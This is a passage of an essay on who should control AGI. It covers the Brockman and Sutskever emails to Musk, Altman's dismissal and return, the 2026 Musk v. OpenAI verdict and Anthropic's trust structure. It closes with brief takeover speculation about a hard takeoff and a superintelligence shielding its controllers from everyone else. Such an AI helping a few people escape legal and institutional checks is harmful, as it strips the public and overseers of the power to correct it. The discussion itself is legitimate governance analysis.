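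Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI. Brockman and Sutskever replied that the negotiation had shown them how important absolute control was to him. They feared that he would keep it once the company made real progress, "despite current intent to the contrary". They pointed out that Musk himself worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that worry, and concluded that it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. The full passage appears in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

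Brockman and Sutskever's argument is better than most of those on the Extropians list in 1999. Lorrey had wanted to find out what candidates really thought about keeping their word. Brockman and Sutskever could accept that Musk meant what he said and still object, because he might change his mind once he had the power to do so. They also rejected his suggestion that their ability to leave would protect them, writing that once the company was close to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it.

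They also had doubts about Altman. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that neither man seems to have taken the criticism well. By OpenAI's own account, Musk left when he did not get majority ownership and full control. Altman became chief executive.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with them. Staff objected, and he was back within days. Sutskever later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). In May 2026 Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether she thought he was telling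 the truth, she said no (Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). The jury did not rule on her account. Whether or not the directors were right to dismiss Altman, they had the authority to remove him but could not make the decision last against the people the company depended on.

Murati was testifying in a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026 an advisory jury of nine took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the verdict. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal. The jurors answered questions only about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026),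 so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Even a ruling on that would not have settled who ought to control a superintelligence.

In July 2026 Musk said that founding OpenAI to offset Google's dominance may have backfired. He thought that OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had sped up the race he had hoped to slow down, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). OpenAI's history is a milder example of the race that Vinge had feared in 1998, because people who feared that one company would win started another, and some of them later left to start a third.

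Anthropic has tried to divide control in advance. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (17 November 2026), its seven founders would together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. But a separate trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and the founders cannot simply outvote it on those seats. This arrangement answers Brockman and Sutskever's objection better than a promise from one founder would, though it gives no vote to people outside the company, whose interests the trust is meant to protect.

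### What nobody has been able to test

The head of an AI company still depends on investors, employees, customers and suppliers, and has to obey courts and governments. Crocker admitted that his own altruism depended on needing other people. If the same is true of a company's founders, their good behaviour today is weak evidence of how they would behave with a decisive lead. Bad behaviour is stronger evidence, since a person who breaks promises when others can punish him is unlikely to become more reliable when they can't.

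The close race between companies is also weaker evidence against a single winner than it looks, because several projects might well be level before a hard takeoff and one could then get far ahead in days. Hanson's account fits what has happened so far, but Yudkowsky's was mainly about what would happen after an AI could do its designers' work. Anthropic's warning about accelerated progress suggests that this part of their disagreement may soon be properly tested for the first time.

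Nobody yet knows whether a superintelligence would keep the values its builders gave it, or whether people would accept its protection. Researchers can study only weaker systems, which people can still switch off and retrain. The arrangements for controlling AI companies are also untested against a superintelligence. Anthropic's trustees can remove directors while the company needs its shareholders and obeys the law, but they might find it much harder if those directors controlled a machine that could protect them from everyone else.
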